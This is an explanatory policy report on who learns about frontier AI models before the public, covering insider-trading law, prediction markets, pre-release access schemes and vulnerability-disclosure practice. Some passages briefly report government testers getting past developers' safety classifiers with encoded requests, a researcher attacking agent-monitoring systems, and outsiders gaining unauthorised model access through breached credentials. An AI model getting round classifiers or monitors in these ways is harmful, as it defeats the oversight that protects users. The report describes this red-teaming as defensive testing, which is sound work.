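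An agreement to keep information confidential does not necessarily include an agreement not to trade on it. In *SEC v. Cuban*, the SEC accused the investor Mark Cuban of agreeing to keep news of a share offering confidential and then selling his stake in the company. A federal court in Texas dismissed the case in 2009 because Cuban had not also agreed not to trade. The appeals court revived it in 2010. According to the law firm Cleary Gottlieb's summary, the appeals court held the view that a person who agrees to confidentiality may be liable for insider trading if both sides implicitly understood that there would be no trading. A jury later cleared Cuban. The SEC does not require a confidentiality agreement to mention trading, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine generally recommends including it, which seems wise for a partner with a large shareholding.

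Banks and investment funds that buy AI models can be both customers and market professionals, which the table does not show. A bank that tests a new model for its analysts is one example. Regulation FD has no exception based on how the bank uses the information, so the developer should get the bank to promise secrecy before telling it about the delay.

Whether Regulation FD covers a preview for thousands of individual users is less clear. Some of them will own shares in a listed developer, but they came to try a chatbot, so the developer may have no reason to expect them to trade on what they learn. A preview that only lets people use the model is probably fine, but telling the same group about a three-month delay would be riskier.

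Regulation FD does not cover disclosures to journalists, though companies often tell them it does. Roush (2007), in *Regulation FD and business journalists*, complained that companies cited the rule to avoid questions they had never intended to answer. If a developer tells a newspaper about a delay, investors learn of it once the newspaper prints the story. Regulation FD does not require the developer to publish the news itself, even if the newspaper holds the story.

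Only the shareholder's case requires a public announcement, and a developer can trigger that requirement without revealing a test result. Suppose it has publicly promised a launch in March, and in late February the chief executive tells a fund manager that March still looks right. Under the SEC's *Proxy Disclosure Enhancements Transition* (2010), a set of staff answers about the rule, a company may privately confirm its own public forecast but should consider what the confirmation adds. A confirmation in January might add little, but one in late February suggests that the model has passed its tests.

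The developer also has to announce the news somewhere investors know to look. The Star's *SpaceX to release results on website, X only, bypassing wire services* (2026) reports that SpaceX said in June it would publish its results only on its website and X account, and encouraged investors to follow both. This is the kind of advance notice the SEC asked for after the Netflix post. Publishing a system card on a research page might not be enough if the company has never told investors about the page, even if many AI researchers read it.

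### News that moves other companies' shares

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasoned about as well as leading American ones and seemed to have cost far less to build. On 27 January, shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell about 17%, cutting its market value by nearly $600 billion. Investors worried that developers would need fewer of its chips.

R1 had been available for anyone to download for a week before the fall, so the fall reflected growing attention as much as new information. A fund that had heard about the model early would have had to guess when other investors would notice it. Even so, advance knowledge of R1 could have been very valuable, and Regulation FD would not have prevented DeepSeek from sharing it with a favoured fund, because DeepSeek was a private foreign company.

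News about OpenAI can have similar effects. In June 2026, a report that it might delay its stock market listing to 2027 hit banks and SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*). If an OpenAI executive had privately told a hedge fund about the delay first, Regulation FD would not have required OpenAI to tell anyone else. The same would have been true if the news had been about a model rather than fundraising. The investment data firm PitchBook (2026) expected bad news in either OpenAI's or Anthropic's prospectus to affect how investors valued other companies.

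Listing OpenAI would close only part of this gap. According to the eCFR, the rule applies to important information "regarding that issuer or its securities". A large listed developer might be about to release a free tool that does most of what a small listed software company charges for. The tool could be disastrous for the software company but immaterial to the developer, which earns its money elsewhere. The developer could then tell a hedge fund about the tool without triggering Regulation FD, and the fund could bet against the software company's shares.

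Extending the rule to private developers would not solve this problem either, unless it also covered information that is important only to other companies. A developer would then have to work out which companies' share prices each release might affect, and for a general-purpose model there could be a great many.

### Shadow trading

Insider trading law may cover some of these trades. In shadow trading, a person uses confidential information about one company to trade the shares of another. *SEC v. Panuwat* was the SEC's first shadow trading case.

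In August 2016 Matthew Panuwat, an executive at the cancer drug company Medivation, learned that Pfizer was about to buy the company. Within minutes he bought options on the shares of Incyte, another cancer drug company of similar size. Medivation's sale suggested that buyers might pay more for companies like Incyte, whose shares rose about 8% when the deal became public. Panuwat made about $107,000.

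He owed no duty to Incyte or its shareholders, so the SEC argued that he had deceived his employer. Under the misappropriation theory, a person commits fraud by secretly trading on information in breach of a duty to its source. Medivation's policy barred employees from using confidential information to trade shares in Medivation or other listed companies. The SEC also relied on his confidentiality agreement and on the ordinary duties of an employee. A jury found him liable in 2024.

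In June 2026, Panuwat asked the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, to overturn the verdict. He argued that Medivation's policies permitted his trades and that upholding the verdict would let companies adopt vague trading policies, according to Law360's *Ex-Pharma Exec Fights SEC 'Shadow Trading' Win At 9th Circ*. The complaint about vagueness has some merit, because nearly every piece of important news affects other companies a little, and employees need to know which trades are off limits. It is weaker when someone buys options on a similar company within minutes of learning about a takeover.

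If the verdict stands, its reasoning applies well to AI. An OpenAI engineer who knows what the next model can do could bet against companies that sell competing software, even though OpenAI has no listed shares. Anthropic's staff could trade on what they know about SpaceX, which owns a competitor but also sells Anthropic computing power. That contract is worth $1.25 billion a month, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). This is $15 billion a year, about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, so an employee who learned that Anthropic planned to end the contract would know something very important about SpaceX.

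Employers and partners can make such cases easier to prove by naming other companies' shares in their trading policies and secrecy agreements. But the theory depends on the trader deceiving someone. If a developer gives a hedge fund early news of a release and lets the fund trade in other companies' shares, the fund has not deceived the developer. There is also no deception if the developer trades for itself. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund, High-Flyer, which could in principle have bet against Nvidia before R1 came out. There is no public evidence that it did, and it is not obvious that US insider trading law would have forbidden such a bet.

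### Prediction markets

People can also bet on AI companies without buying shares. On a prediction market, traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, such as the release of a model by a certain date. Traders on these markets also priced Anthropic before it was listed. Mowshowitz noted that the company's price there fell about 4% in response to its third-quarter revenue.

Suppose a contract pays $1 if a developer releases its next model by Friday, and costs 30 cents because most traders expect a delay. An employee who has seen the launch schedule buys 10,000 contracts for $3,000 and collects $10,000. The $7,000 profit comes from people who could not have known the date. The information might not affect any company's share price, since a launch on Friday rather than Monday may be worth nothing to shareholders.

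Regulation FD fits this problem poorly because it covers what a company tells market professionals and shareholders, and here the company has told nobody. Other law may apply to the employee. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates many of these contracts, has an anti-fraud rule modelled on the SEC's that can apply to people who misuse confidential information. A developer can also forbid such bets, and it should probably extend the ban to outside testers, who often know roughly when a model will launch.

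### Harms that do not depend on trading

The developer that has delayed its launch may tell the safety institute and a partner without telling the public. If neither of them trades, nothing Regulation FD exists to prevent has happened, but the arrangement may still be unfair.

The partner now knows that the model will arrive three months late, so it can postpone its own product, move its engineers to other work and perhaps sign up with another supplier. A competitor that planned around the original date will find out much later. The harm is to competition, and it would be just as large if both companies were private and nobody could buy their shares.

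Safety raises a different problem because the people who most need the information may not be investors. If the developer's existing model has a weaker form of the same hacking ability, companies with poorly protected networks would benefit from an early warning. Regulation FD gives them no right to one, and a developer that tells nobody about the result complies with the rule.

The rule could sometimes work against safety. Suppose the chief executive had explained to the fund manager how the model got into the networks. The company would have to publish any material part of that explanation, though it might be safer to tell only the people who can fix the weaknesses. Companies can usually avoid this conflict by keeping technical details out of conversations with investors, who need to know that the launch is late and roughly why, but not how to repeat the attack.

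Confidential disclosure also limits public oversight. If the institute receives the result in confidence and advises the government to do nothing, voters and legislators cannot judge that advice and may not know the institute gave it. Telling the institute is still probably better than telling nobody, but the SEC allows such disclosure because regulators are unlikely to trade, which has no bearing on whether the institute used the information well.

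Other laws deal with some of these harms more directly. SpaceX's prospectus lists the EU's AI Act and the frontier AI laws of California and New York among the regulatory risks facing xAI, according to MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026). Those laws apply whether or not the information would interest an investor, and they can cover private companies such as OpenAI.

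## Who learns about a frontier model before the public

Officials and partners get early information about frontier models through AI laws, private contracts, voluntary testing agreements and a US government framework. The framework was completed in summer 2026, and its text is secret. Judging whether a head start is fair requires knowing who learned what, and when. Developers rarely publish this in one place, so outsiders usually have to gather it from launch announcements, system cards, court papers and news reports.

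### How to reconstruct a disclosure sequence

For each early recipient, record:

1. who it was, as specifically as possible
2. what it received: use of the model, test results, or only notice of a release
3. its lead time over the public
4. the legal basis, such as a statute, a contract or a voluntary agreement
5. the secrecy terms
6. what the public later learned, and when

A company that can use a model early can test it or build a product on it. One that has only seen the developer's test results can't check them. Someone who knows only the release date can still rearrange a product launch or place a bet.

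The length of a partner's lead over the public depends on whether it is measured to the model's announcement or to its release. Suppose a developer gives a partner a new model on 1 May, announces it on 10 May and opens it to everyone on 1 June. The partner knows about the model nine days before the public does and can use it 31 days before. If the public only ever gets a weaker version, the partner's lead in using the full model never ends.

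A record of who learned about a model early should usually name the agency, not just "the government", because one agency may be testing the model while another has only a list of the developer's customers. If it isn't publicly known whether a bank had early access, the record should say "unknown", since a blank looks like "no". It should also give the source of each entry, because a dated document is better evidence than a newspaper's account of what an executive told staff.

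### GPT-2 and the 2024 testing agreements

GPT-2's release is unusually easy to reconstruct because OpenAI described most of it. OpenAI published the smallest model, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), in February 2019 and the largest, with 1.5 billion, that November. Its research partners could use the larger models before the public could, but the public had known from the start that those models existed. According to Solaiman and colleagues, OpenAI also stayed in touch with researchers who had built similar models, some of whom were withholding theirs.

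Governments later began to get regular early access. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The US and UK institutes then jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its launch on 22 October 2024. They published their findings on 19 November, four weeks after the public could start using the model.

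### Gemini 2.5 Pro: access first, test results later

Google launched Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 as an "experimental" model for developers and paying subscribers, and opened it to free users within days. It published the model card, its name for a short system card, on 16 April, 22 days after the launch. Until then, only Google and anyone it had told privately knew how the model had done in safety tests.

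Google said that an experimental release is a way to collect feedback and that it had tested the model internally first. This would be a fair reason to delay a report on a model with a few hundred trial users, but it is a much weaker reason when anybody with a free account could use the model.

It is still unclear which outsiders, if any, had access to the model before 25 March. Google's published release stages include trusted external testers, but this general policy is not evidence that the company followed every stage for this model.

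### Claude Mythos: partners first

In 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because the model was so good at finding flaws in software. Anthropic gave it to selected partners, who used it to look for flaws in important software through a programme called Project Glasswing.

| Date in 2026 | Recipient | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| March, exact day unknown | US officials | A warning about the model's abilities |
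| 26 March | Public | Notice that the model existed, through leaked drafts of a blog post |
| 7 April | Public | Anthropic's announcement |
| 7 April | More than 40 companies and other organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Nvidia and the Linux Foundation | Use of the model |
| 7 April | Several unauthorised users | Use of the model |
| April | Large US banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Goldman Sachs | Use of the model for testing |
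| By early June | About 200 organisations in total | Use of the model |
| 9 June | Public | Use of Claude Fable 5, a related model with more safeguards |

The partners had a 63-day lead in using a model of this class, from 7 April to 9 June. Their lead in knowing about it is harder to establish. Anthropic announced the programme and many of its members on the same day, so those members must have agreed to join earlier, but neither the date Anthropic first approached them nor the secrecy terms in their contracts are public.

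The lead in hacking and cyber defence continued after 9 June. Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but when Fable's safeguards flag a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model answers instead. Mythos 5 users get fuller answers in some of those areas. Anthropic released new versions of both models in September and November.

The public learned about the model from a leak 12 days before the announcement. On launch day, a few members of a private online chat group got into the model using details from another company's data breach. Bloomberg reported the access two weeks later. Anthropic had planned a different sequence, but a plan for who hears first can only list the intended recipients.

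A good record of early access also includes those who didn't get it. European banks without access worried about falling behind, and the French developer Mistral began building a model for them. Anthropic refused a request for access from a member of a Chinese think tank.

The American banks began testing the model after Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called in financial executives to warn them about it. Anthropic was a private company then, so Regulation FD did not apply. Now that it is listed, it would need these banks to promise secrecy before privately giving them material news about itself.

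### The June 2026 executive order

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models on 2 June 2026. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, reported that it asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess their models before release. The steps, as summarised in Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026), are:

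1. The National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how good models are at hacking and related tasks.
2. A model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. The government invites its developer to provide access up to 30 days before release.
4. The government also asks the developer to work with it in choosing partners who will get the model early, to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

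The order creates two groups of early recipients, government agencies and the chosen partners. The 30-day maximum applies to the agencies, and the law firm's summary gives no figure for the partners. Outsiders can't work out whether a model is covered because the measuring process is classified.

Participation is voluntary, and the order prohibits a mandatory licence or advance clearance for AI models. OpenAI said within days that it would comply, according to *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (Dent, 2026).

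A Commerce Department order a week later makes the word "voluntary" harder to accept. On 12 June, three days after Anthropic put Fable 5 on public sale, the department used export controls to bar anyone who was not a US national from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, wherever they were. In response, Anthropic withdrew both models from all customers. It began restoring Mythos 5 to some American organisations on 26 June and fully restored both models on 1 July. The department did not use the order to compel cooperation, but any developer deciding whether to cooperate would have noticed it. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system.

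That description seems about right for the strongest models. A company can legally decline to take part, but it has seen the government force a competitor to withdraw its two best products at short notice.

### GPT-5.6: partners the government approved

On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but did not release it to the public. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*, reported that the strongest version, Sol, went to roughly 20 partners, and that the US government had approved each one by name. It was the first time an American developer had released a model this way.

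OpenAI probably proposed the partners and the government cleared them. The News International's *OpenAI delays public launch of GPT-5.6 amid US government vetting* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared the partners' details with the authorities. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). It is not publicly known whether officials turned anyone down.

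OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, so the partners could use it 13 days before everyone else. They are not known to have had a head start on the 26 June announcement, though OpenAI must have contacted at least some of them before it.

The government's own lead time is unknown. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* that CAISI ran the review and that the commerce secretary, the Treasury secretary and the national cyber director also took part. A full 30 days of access before the public launch would have started on 9 June. If "release" means the preview for 20 partners, the 30 days would have started on 27 May, before the order existed. The order's limit has little meaning until someone defines whether it counts back from the preview or the public launch.

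Stan's account also suggests that the review covered the model's abilities in biology as well as hacking, although the process in the June order concerns cyber capabilities. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions, and Altman said the company made "many changes" during the talks, but the public got no list of them. Officials therefore learned about the model early and, through their questions, helped shape what OpenAI released.

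OpenAI cooperated reluctantly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Rollout To Trusted Partners Following US Government Request* describes the preview as a stopgap until the government had a framework for evaluating advanced models, and reports that OpenAI opposed making government previews a permanent requirement.

### The framework the government will not publish

The White House said it had finished the framework by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

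Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, asked for the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets people request federal records. It sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) argues in the group's account of the case, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release their products and which customers get access. The group is a party to the dispute, so its account is not neutral, but the government later described records that support the claim about customers.

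The government handed over 132 pages in mid-September. The commentator Marcus (2026), in the post *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, was pleasantly surprised by the speed but called the framework only "very partly" revealed. Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the text of the framework, its legal basis, the identity of the "trusted partners", and the terms on which AI companies join a clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. GOLD EAGLE appears to be the clearinghouse that the June order required the Treasury to set up, where companies and agencies coordinate how they search for software flaws and distribute fixes.

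The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that the administration had declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group in September. The refusal came in a letter of 30 October from the Office of the National Cyber Director, with an index describing each record that the government was withholding. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the index:

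| Record | Pages | Date |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | 31 July |
| Draft executive order on AI security, discussing legal authority | 7 | 24 May |
| 28 messages telling AI developers which trusted partners could have a model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September |

The index lists no terms for joining GOLD EAGLE.

Even without the messages' text, the index shows that the government was still clearing partners after GPT-5.6 had gone on general release and the framework was complete. The 28 messages span 84 days, an average of one every three days. The first is dated the day before OpenAI's preview began and Anthropic started restoring access to Mythos 5, so it could concern either company. The last date may only reflect when officials stopped searching for records, so clearances could have continued after 17 September.

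The government also says in the index that it derived the partners' names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted for national security purposes. This fits the reports that the developer of GPT-5.6 proposes customers and officials approve them.

The government says it is withholding the records because releasing the framework and the partners' names could damage national security, and because a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information protects them. It also treats the names as confidential business information, and the framework and draft order as protected internal deliberations and legal advice. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these grounds as of early November. Partners' names need not be secret, since Anthropic announced many of its Glasswing partners itself, though a developer's complete customer list is more sensitive.

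Conner lists other things that outsiders don't know, including which models the framework covers, who is allowed to read it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The last matters a great deal to the UK AI Security Institute, because the export controls on Anthropic's models barred foreign nationals everywhere, and a similar restriction before release would prevent joint testing like the US and UK did in 2024.

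On 29 September the White House announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. A month later, the government still refused to publish the framework.

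### What the EU's rules require

The EU, California and New York publish their rules, so outsiders can at least see what officials are supposed to receive.

Under the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model's training passes 10^25 computing operations, or after the developer learns that it will. Suppose a model passes this threshold on 1 March and goes on sale on 1 September. The Commission should know about the model by 15 March, 170 days before the public can use it. Since developers plan training runs in advance, the notice may be due even earlier.

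From this early notice, the Commission learns that a large model exists, but little about what it can do. It gets more detail through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which it published in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to give the Commission's AI Office a report on a model's most serious risks by the time the model reaches the market. A company acting in good faith can send an interim report and deliver the full version up to 15 business days later, which is about as long as the public waited for Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card.

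The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except for any that national security law requires. That exception could become important if American agencies classify more of their findings about American models. The public is due only a summary, and only if publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, though the Act still applies to it. The Act also requires developers to send documentation on a model's abilities and limits to companies that build the model into their own products, and the public may not see this information.

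The Commission will therefore often hear about a model well before American agencies receive it under the June order. But the agencies can test the model before launch, which is much more useful than a notice. The Commission can demand access to a model and evaluate it, but a developer can sell the model in Europe without waiting for an evaluation.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk in the report and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The law has no exception for experimental releases, so Google would probably violate it by repeating the Gemini 2.5 Pro sequence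 today with a model above the threshold.

Whether early access triggers SB 53's reporting requirement depends on what counts as deployment. The law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, but excludes access mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A safety institute could therefore test a model for months without triggering the report. A partner that scans its own software for flaws is using the model more than evaluating it, so Anthropic's April release to its Glasswing partners was probably a deployment, even though the public could not use the model. On this reading, a developer that releases a model to partners first must publish its report when they get access.

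SB 53 requires large developers to send private risk summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The summaries cover models that developers use internally, so the office may learn about a model that the company has not announced. They are exempt from the state's public records law. Developers must also tell the office about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or faster if someone could soon be killed or seriously hurt. From 2027, the office will publish annual reports on these incidents, but only in anonymous, combined form.

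New York's RAISE Act should take effect on 1 January 2027. The state agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds and the same deadline for the public report. Its deadline for reporting incidents is 72 hours, much shorter than SB 53's. The reports will go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which will publish its own annual reports from 2028. Both state laws could face a court challenge, because Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to contest state AI laws that conflict with federal policy.

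Neither state requires developers to let officials use a model before launch, so neither creates the kind of head start that federal agencies had with GPT-5.6.

### The arrangements compared

The table shows what outsiders could establish by early December 2026. Unless otherwise noted, each lead in the fourth column is the time before the public could use the model.

| Arrangement | Early recipients | What they receive | Lead over the public | Legal basis and secrecy | What the public learns |
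|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Four research organisations | Use of larger models | At most about nine months; exact dates not publicly known | Partnerships, with a legal agreement, a secure interface or both | Partners' names and research findings |
| US and UK testing agreements (2024) | The two safety institutes | Use of models | Not publicly known | Voluntary agreements; full terms not publicly known | Joint findings, four weeks after launch for Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
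| Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025) | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | Model card, 22 days after launch |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | US officials | A warning | Not publicly known | Not publicly known | That Anthropic gave a warning |
| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | More than 40 organisations, later about 200 | Use of the model | 63 days until Fable 5; no end date for the full hacking abilities | Contracts; secrecy terms not publicly known | Many partners' names, on the day of the announcement |
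| GPT-5.6 (2026) | CAISI and other federal bodies | Information for a review; extent of access not publicly known | Not publicly known | Government request; secrecy terms not publicly known | That OpenAI made changes, but not which |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | About 20 partners | Use of the model | 13 days | Government approval of each partner; secrecy terms not publicly known | That the preview took place; full list of partners not publicly known |
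| US framework (from August 2026) | Federal agencies and trusted partners | Use of covered models | Up to 30 days for agencies under the June order; partners' lead not publicly known | Voluntary; text and partners' names withheld | That the framework exists and is seven pages long |
| EU AI Act and code | European Commission | Notice of large models, then a risk report | Often months for the notice; little or none for the report | Statute and voluntary code; the Commission must protect trade secrets | A summary, if necessary to assess or reduce risks |
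| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports | Varies | Statute; exempt from public records law | Transparency report by the time of deployment |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | New state AI office | Incident reports and company disclosures | Varies | Statute | Transparency report by the time of deployment |

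## When telling one audience first is justified

Anthropic's Glasswing partners had a model that other companies could not lawfully get. Legal scholars have debated since the 1970s whether such an advantage is unfair in itself or only when people use it in certain ways. Most of that debate concerns share trading, and only some of it applies to AI.

### Equal access and its critics

Victor Brudney, a Harvard law professor, made the best-known case for equal access in *Insiders, Outsiders, and Informational Advantages under the Federal Securities Laws* (1979). He argued that the law should stop people from trading on important information that the other party to the trade could not lawfully obtain, no matter how hard they worked or how much they paid.

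Brudney would let investors trade on information that others don't have but could have obtained. For example, an investor who paid someone to count the lorries leaving a factory, and worked out that sales were rising, could trade on that because other investors could have counted the lorries too. But a director who hears about a merger in a board meeting has an advantage that the person selling the shares couldn't get through any amount of effort. Justice Harry Blackmun relied on a similar idea in his dissent in *Chiarella*, the 1980 case in which the Supreme Court began to move away from equal access.

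Outside securities trading, Brudney's argument is strongest when the recipient uses the information against someone who lacks it. A partner that knows a launch is three months late can renegotiate a contract with a supplier that still expects it on time, much as the director can buy shares from an uninformed seller. A safety institute with exclusive access to an unreleased model, by contrast, isn't bargaining with anyone. Exclusive access isn't unfair in itself, just as it isn't unfair for a fire inspector to enter a locked building.

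The argument also permits some things that look unfair. Suppose a developer sold early access to anyone who paid $10 million. Brudney would have little to object to, because outsiders could lawfully obtain it, even though most of the people the model might affect couldn't afford it.

Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against equal access in *Insider Trading, Secret Agents, Evidentiary Privileges, and the Production of Information* (1981). He argued that information costs money to produce, and people will produce less of it if they have to share it with everyone at once. He also thought unequal access often reflects earlier investments. Executives know more about their company than outsiders do partly because they spent years working towards the job.

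The argument about incentives is a good one for ordinary product news, because a developer that had to tell every competitor whatever it told one partner would probably work with fewer partners. The argument is much weaker for dangerous information. Someone who discovers a way into a popular operating system may be able to sell it to criminals for more than the manufacturer would pay. The highest bidder can then be the buyer who will do the most damage, because the victims have no part in the sale.

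In *On Insider Trading, Markets, and "Negative" Property Rights in Information* (2001), Zohar Goshen and Gideon Parchomovsky also treat information as property, but they focus on who will put it to the best use. They favour analysts and professional investors over company insiders, because many of them compete to find information and their trading makes share prices more accurate. The ban on insider trading gives these professionals a "negative" property right, which means they can't demand information from a company but can count on insiders not trading ahead of them.

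This theory is the most useful of the three outside securities markets, since it justifies an advantage by how it benefits other people. But the benefit depends on competition. If one fund overvalues a company, its rivals can make money by correcting the mistake. No one has that financial incentive to correct a safety tester who was too lenient, or to expose a partner that found a serious flaw and kept quiet about it. Early access to a new model therefore needs some other check on how recipients use it.

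### A test based on purpose

A simple test is that a developer is justified in telling one audience first if:

1. the recipient can reduce some harm
2. it needs the information before the public does in order to reduce it
3. it receives no more than the task requires

This tool helps judge whether a head start is fair, not whether it is legal. What Regulation FD requires depends on who is likely to trade, so it can allow a head start that serves no good purpose and require publication even when the purpose is excellent.

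Telling **safety testers** first is usually justified. Charnock and colleagues describe how the UK and US institutes tested unreleased versions of the classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI use to block dangerous requests. The institutes found several ways around them, including requests written in code, and the developers strengthened the safeguards. Separately, a researcher at the evaluator METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found new weaknesses. Testing after a launch would also have been useful, but users would have had the weaker safeguards in the meantime. Testers may need very deep access to the model, but they rarely need commercial information such as sales forecasts.

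Telling **defenders of computer systems** first is justified if they can act on the information. A company that maintains a vulnerable program can fix it, but a hospital that runs the program usually can't, so telling the hospital exactly how the flaw works achieves little and increases the risk of a leak. The hospital might still benefit from knowing when an urgent update is coming, so that it can have staff ready.

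**Other government agencies** have to qualify for early access one at a time. A cybersecurity agency can help power companies prepare, and a finance ministry may be able to do the same for banks. An agency drafting long-term AI rules can generally wait until the developer publishes. The hardest cases are intelligence agencies that both protect networks and break into foreign ones, since they might prefer to leave a flaw unfixed.

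Giving **commercial partners** early access is justified for some purposes but not others. Microsoft could use Claude Mythos to find flaws in Windows. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report on giving cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers have, counts more than 1.4 billion active Microsoft devices. The same access could also help Microsoft build a better coding product than its competitors, which wouldn't protect anyone. A developer can limit early use to a partner's security team, but it will have trouble checking what that team passes on to colleagues.

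A head start is also easier to justify when partners can share what they find, because a flaw in shared software threatens everyone who uses it. Glasswing partners at first had to keep their findings inside the programme, according to Quartz (2026), which weakened the case for telling them first. In May Anthropic began telling partners that they could share findings with regulators, open-source maintainers and the public, as long as they disclosed them responsibly.

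Telling **investors** first is almost never justified. A fund that hears about a dangerous capability can sell its shares in the developer, which makes the model no safer. A press release would warn the market faster than the resulting fall in the share price, which someone who agrees with Easterbrook might defend as a warning, and would also describe the danger. The main exception is an investor whose money the developer urgently needs to fix the problem, and who can promise secrecy before being told.

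### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

Computer security has the most experience with telling one audience first. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder of a software flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. Art Manion, who then managed vulnerability analysis at the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a group at Carnegie Mellon University that helps companies handle such reports, explained the process to a Senate committee. The steps in Manion (2018), in *Written Testimony of Art Manion*, are:

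1. **Discovery.** Someone finds a flaw.
2. **Reporting.** The finder privately tells the company that makes the software, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC.
3. **Validation.** The company checks that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
4. **Remediation.** The company writes and tests a fix, and plans the announcement.
5. **Public awareness.** The company or the finder publishes the flaw along with the fix.

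The process ends only when most users have installed the fix. There is usually an embargo between reporting and publication, during which everyone who knows about the flaw keeps it secret.

Manion considers the process largely solved when one researcher reports a flaw to one company, but much harder when the flaw affects many companies. He recommends following the supply chain, telling the companies that made the faulty part first and then those that build it into their own products. In rare cases, the big cloud companies and operators of critical infrastructure should also hear before the public. A company that refuses to keep secrets for long may have to be told late, even if it has a lot of work to do.

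Fixed deadlines stop a company from using the embargo to avoid fixing anything. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, gives companies 90 days to fix a flaw. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, if a fix arrives in time, the team normally waits another 30 days before publishing technical details, so that users can install the fix. If no fix arrives, the team publishes when the 90 days are up, though it may allow two more weeks if a fix is close. The deadline is seven days for a flaw that attackers are already using.

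In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial in which it announces that it has reported a flaw within a week of doing so. It names the company, the product and the deadline, but doesn't describe the flaw. Users learn that something is wrong while the dangerous details stay secret, and companies that build on the product know to ask about it.

AI developers have adopted similar policies for flaws their models find in other people's software. OpenAI published one in June 2025 (*Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure*). Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* currently allows 90 days, but for flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027, the target drops to 30 days for the most serious and 45 for the rest. If Anthropic reports a critical flaw on 4 January 2027, the deadline is 3 February, or 17 February if the maintainers are making progress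 and ask for more time. If they release a fix on 20 January, Anthropic would generally hold back the full technical details until 19 February.

A shorter deadline makes sense if attackers with similar AI models would soon find the same flaw, because secrecy then protects users for less time. But finding flaws has become much faster than fixing them. By 2 November Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of fixes for 629 of the flaws, or about 12%. Some reports were only days old, so the share should rise. Still, volunteers maintain many of these projects, and a deadline doesn't give them more time. Anthropic says it tries to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it many reports.

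Deadlines are also less effective if the finder doesn't keep to them, because a software company that expects exceptions has less reason to hurry. Within about three weeks of the launch of Anthropic's public dashboard, the security company VulnCheck counted 10 findings that had passed the 90-day limit without publication. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since its policy allows exceptions.

### Spectre and Meltdown

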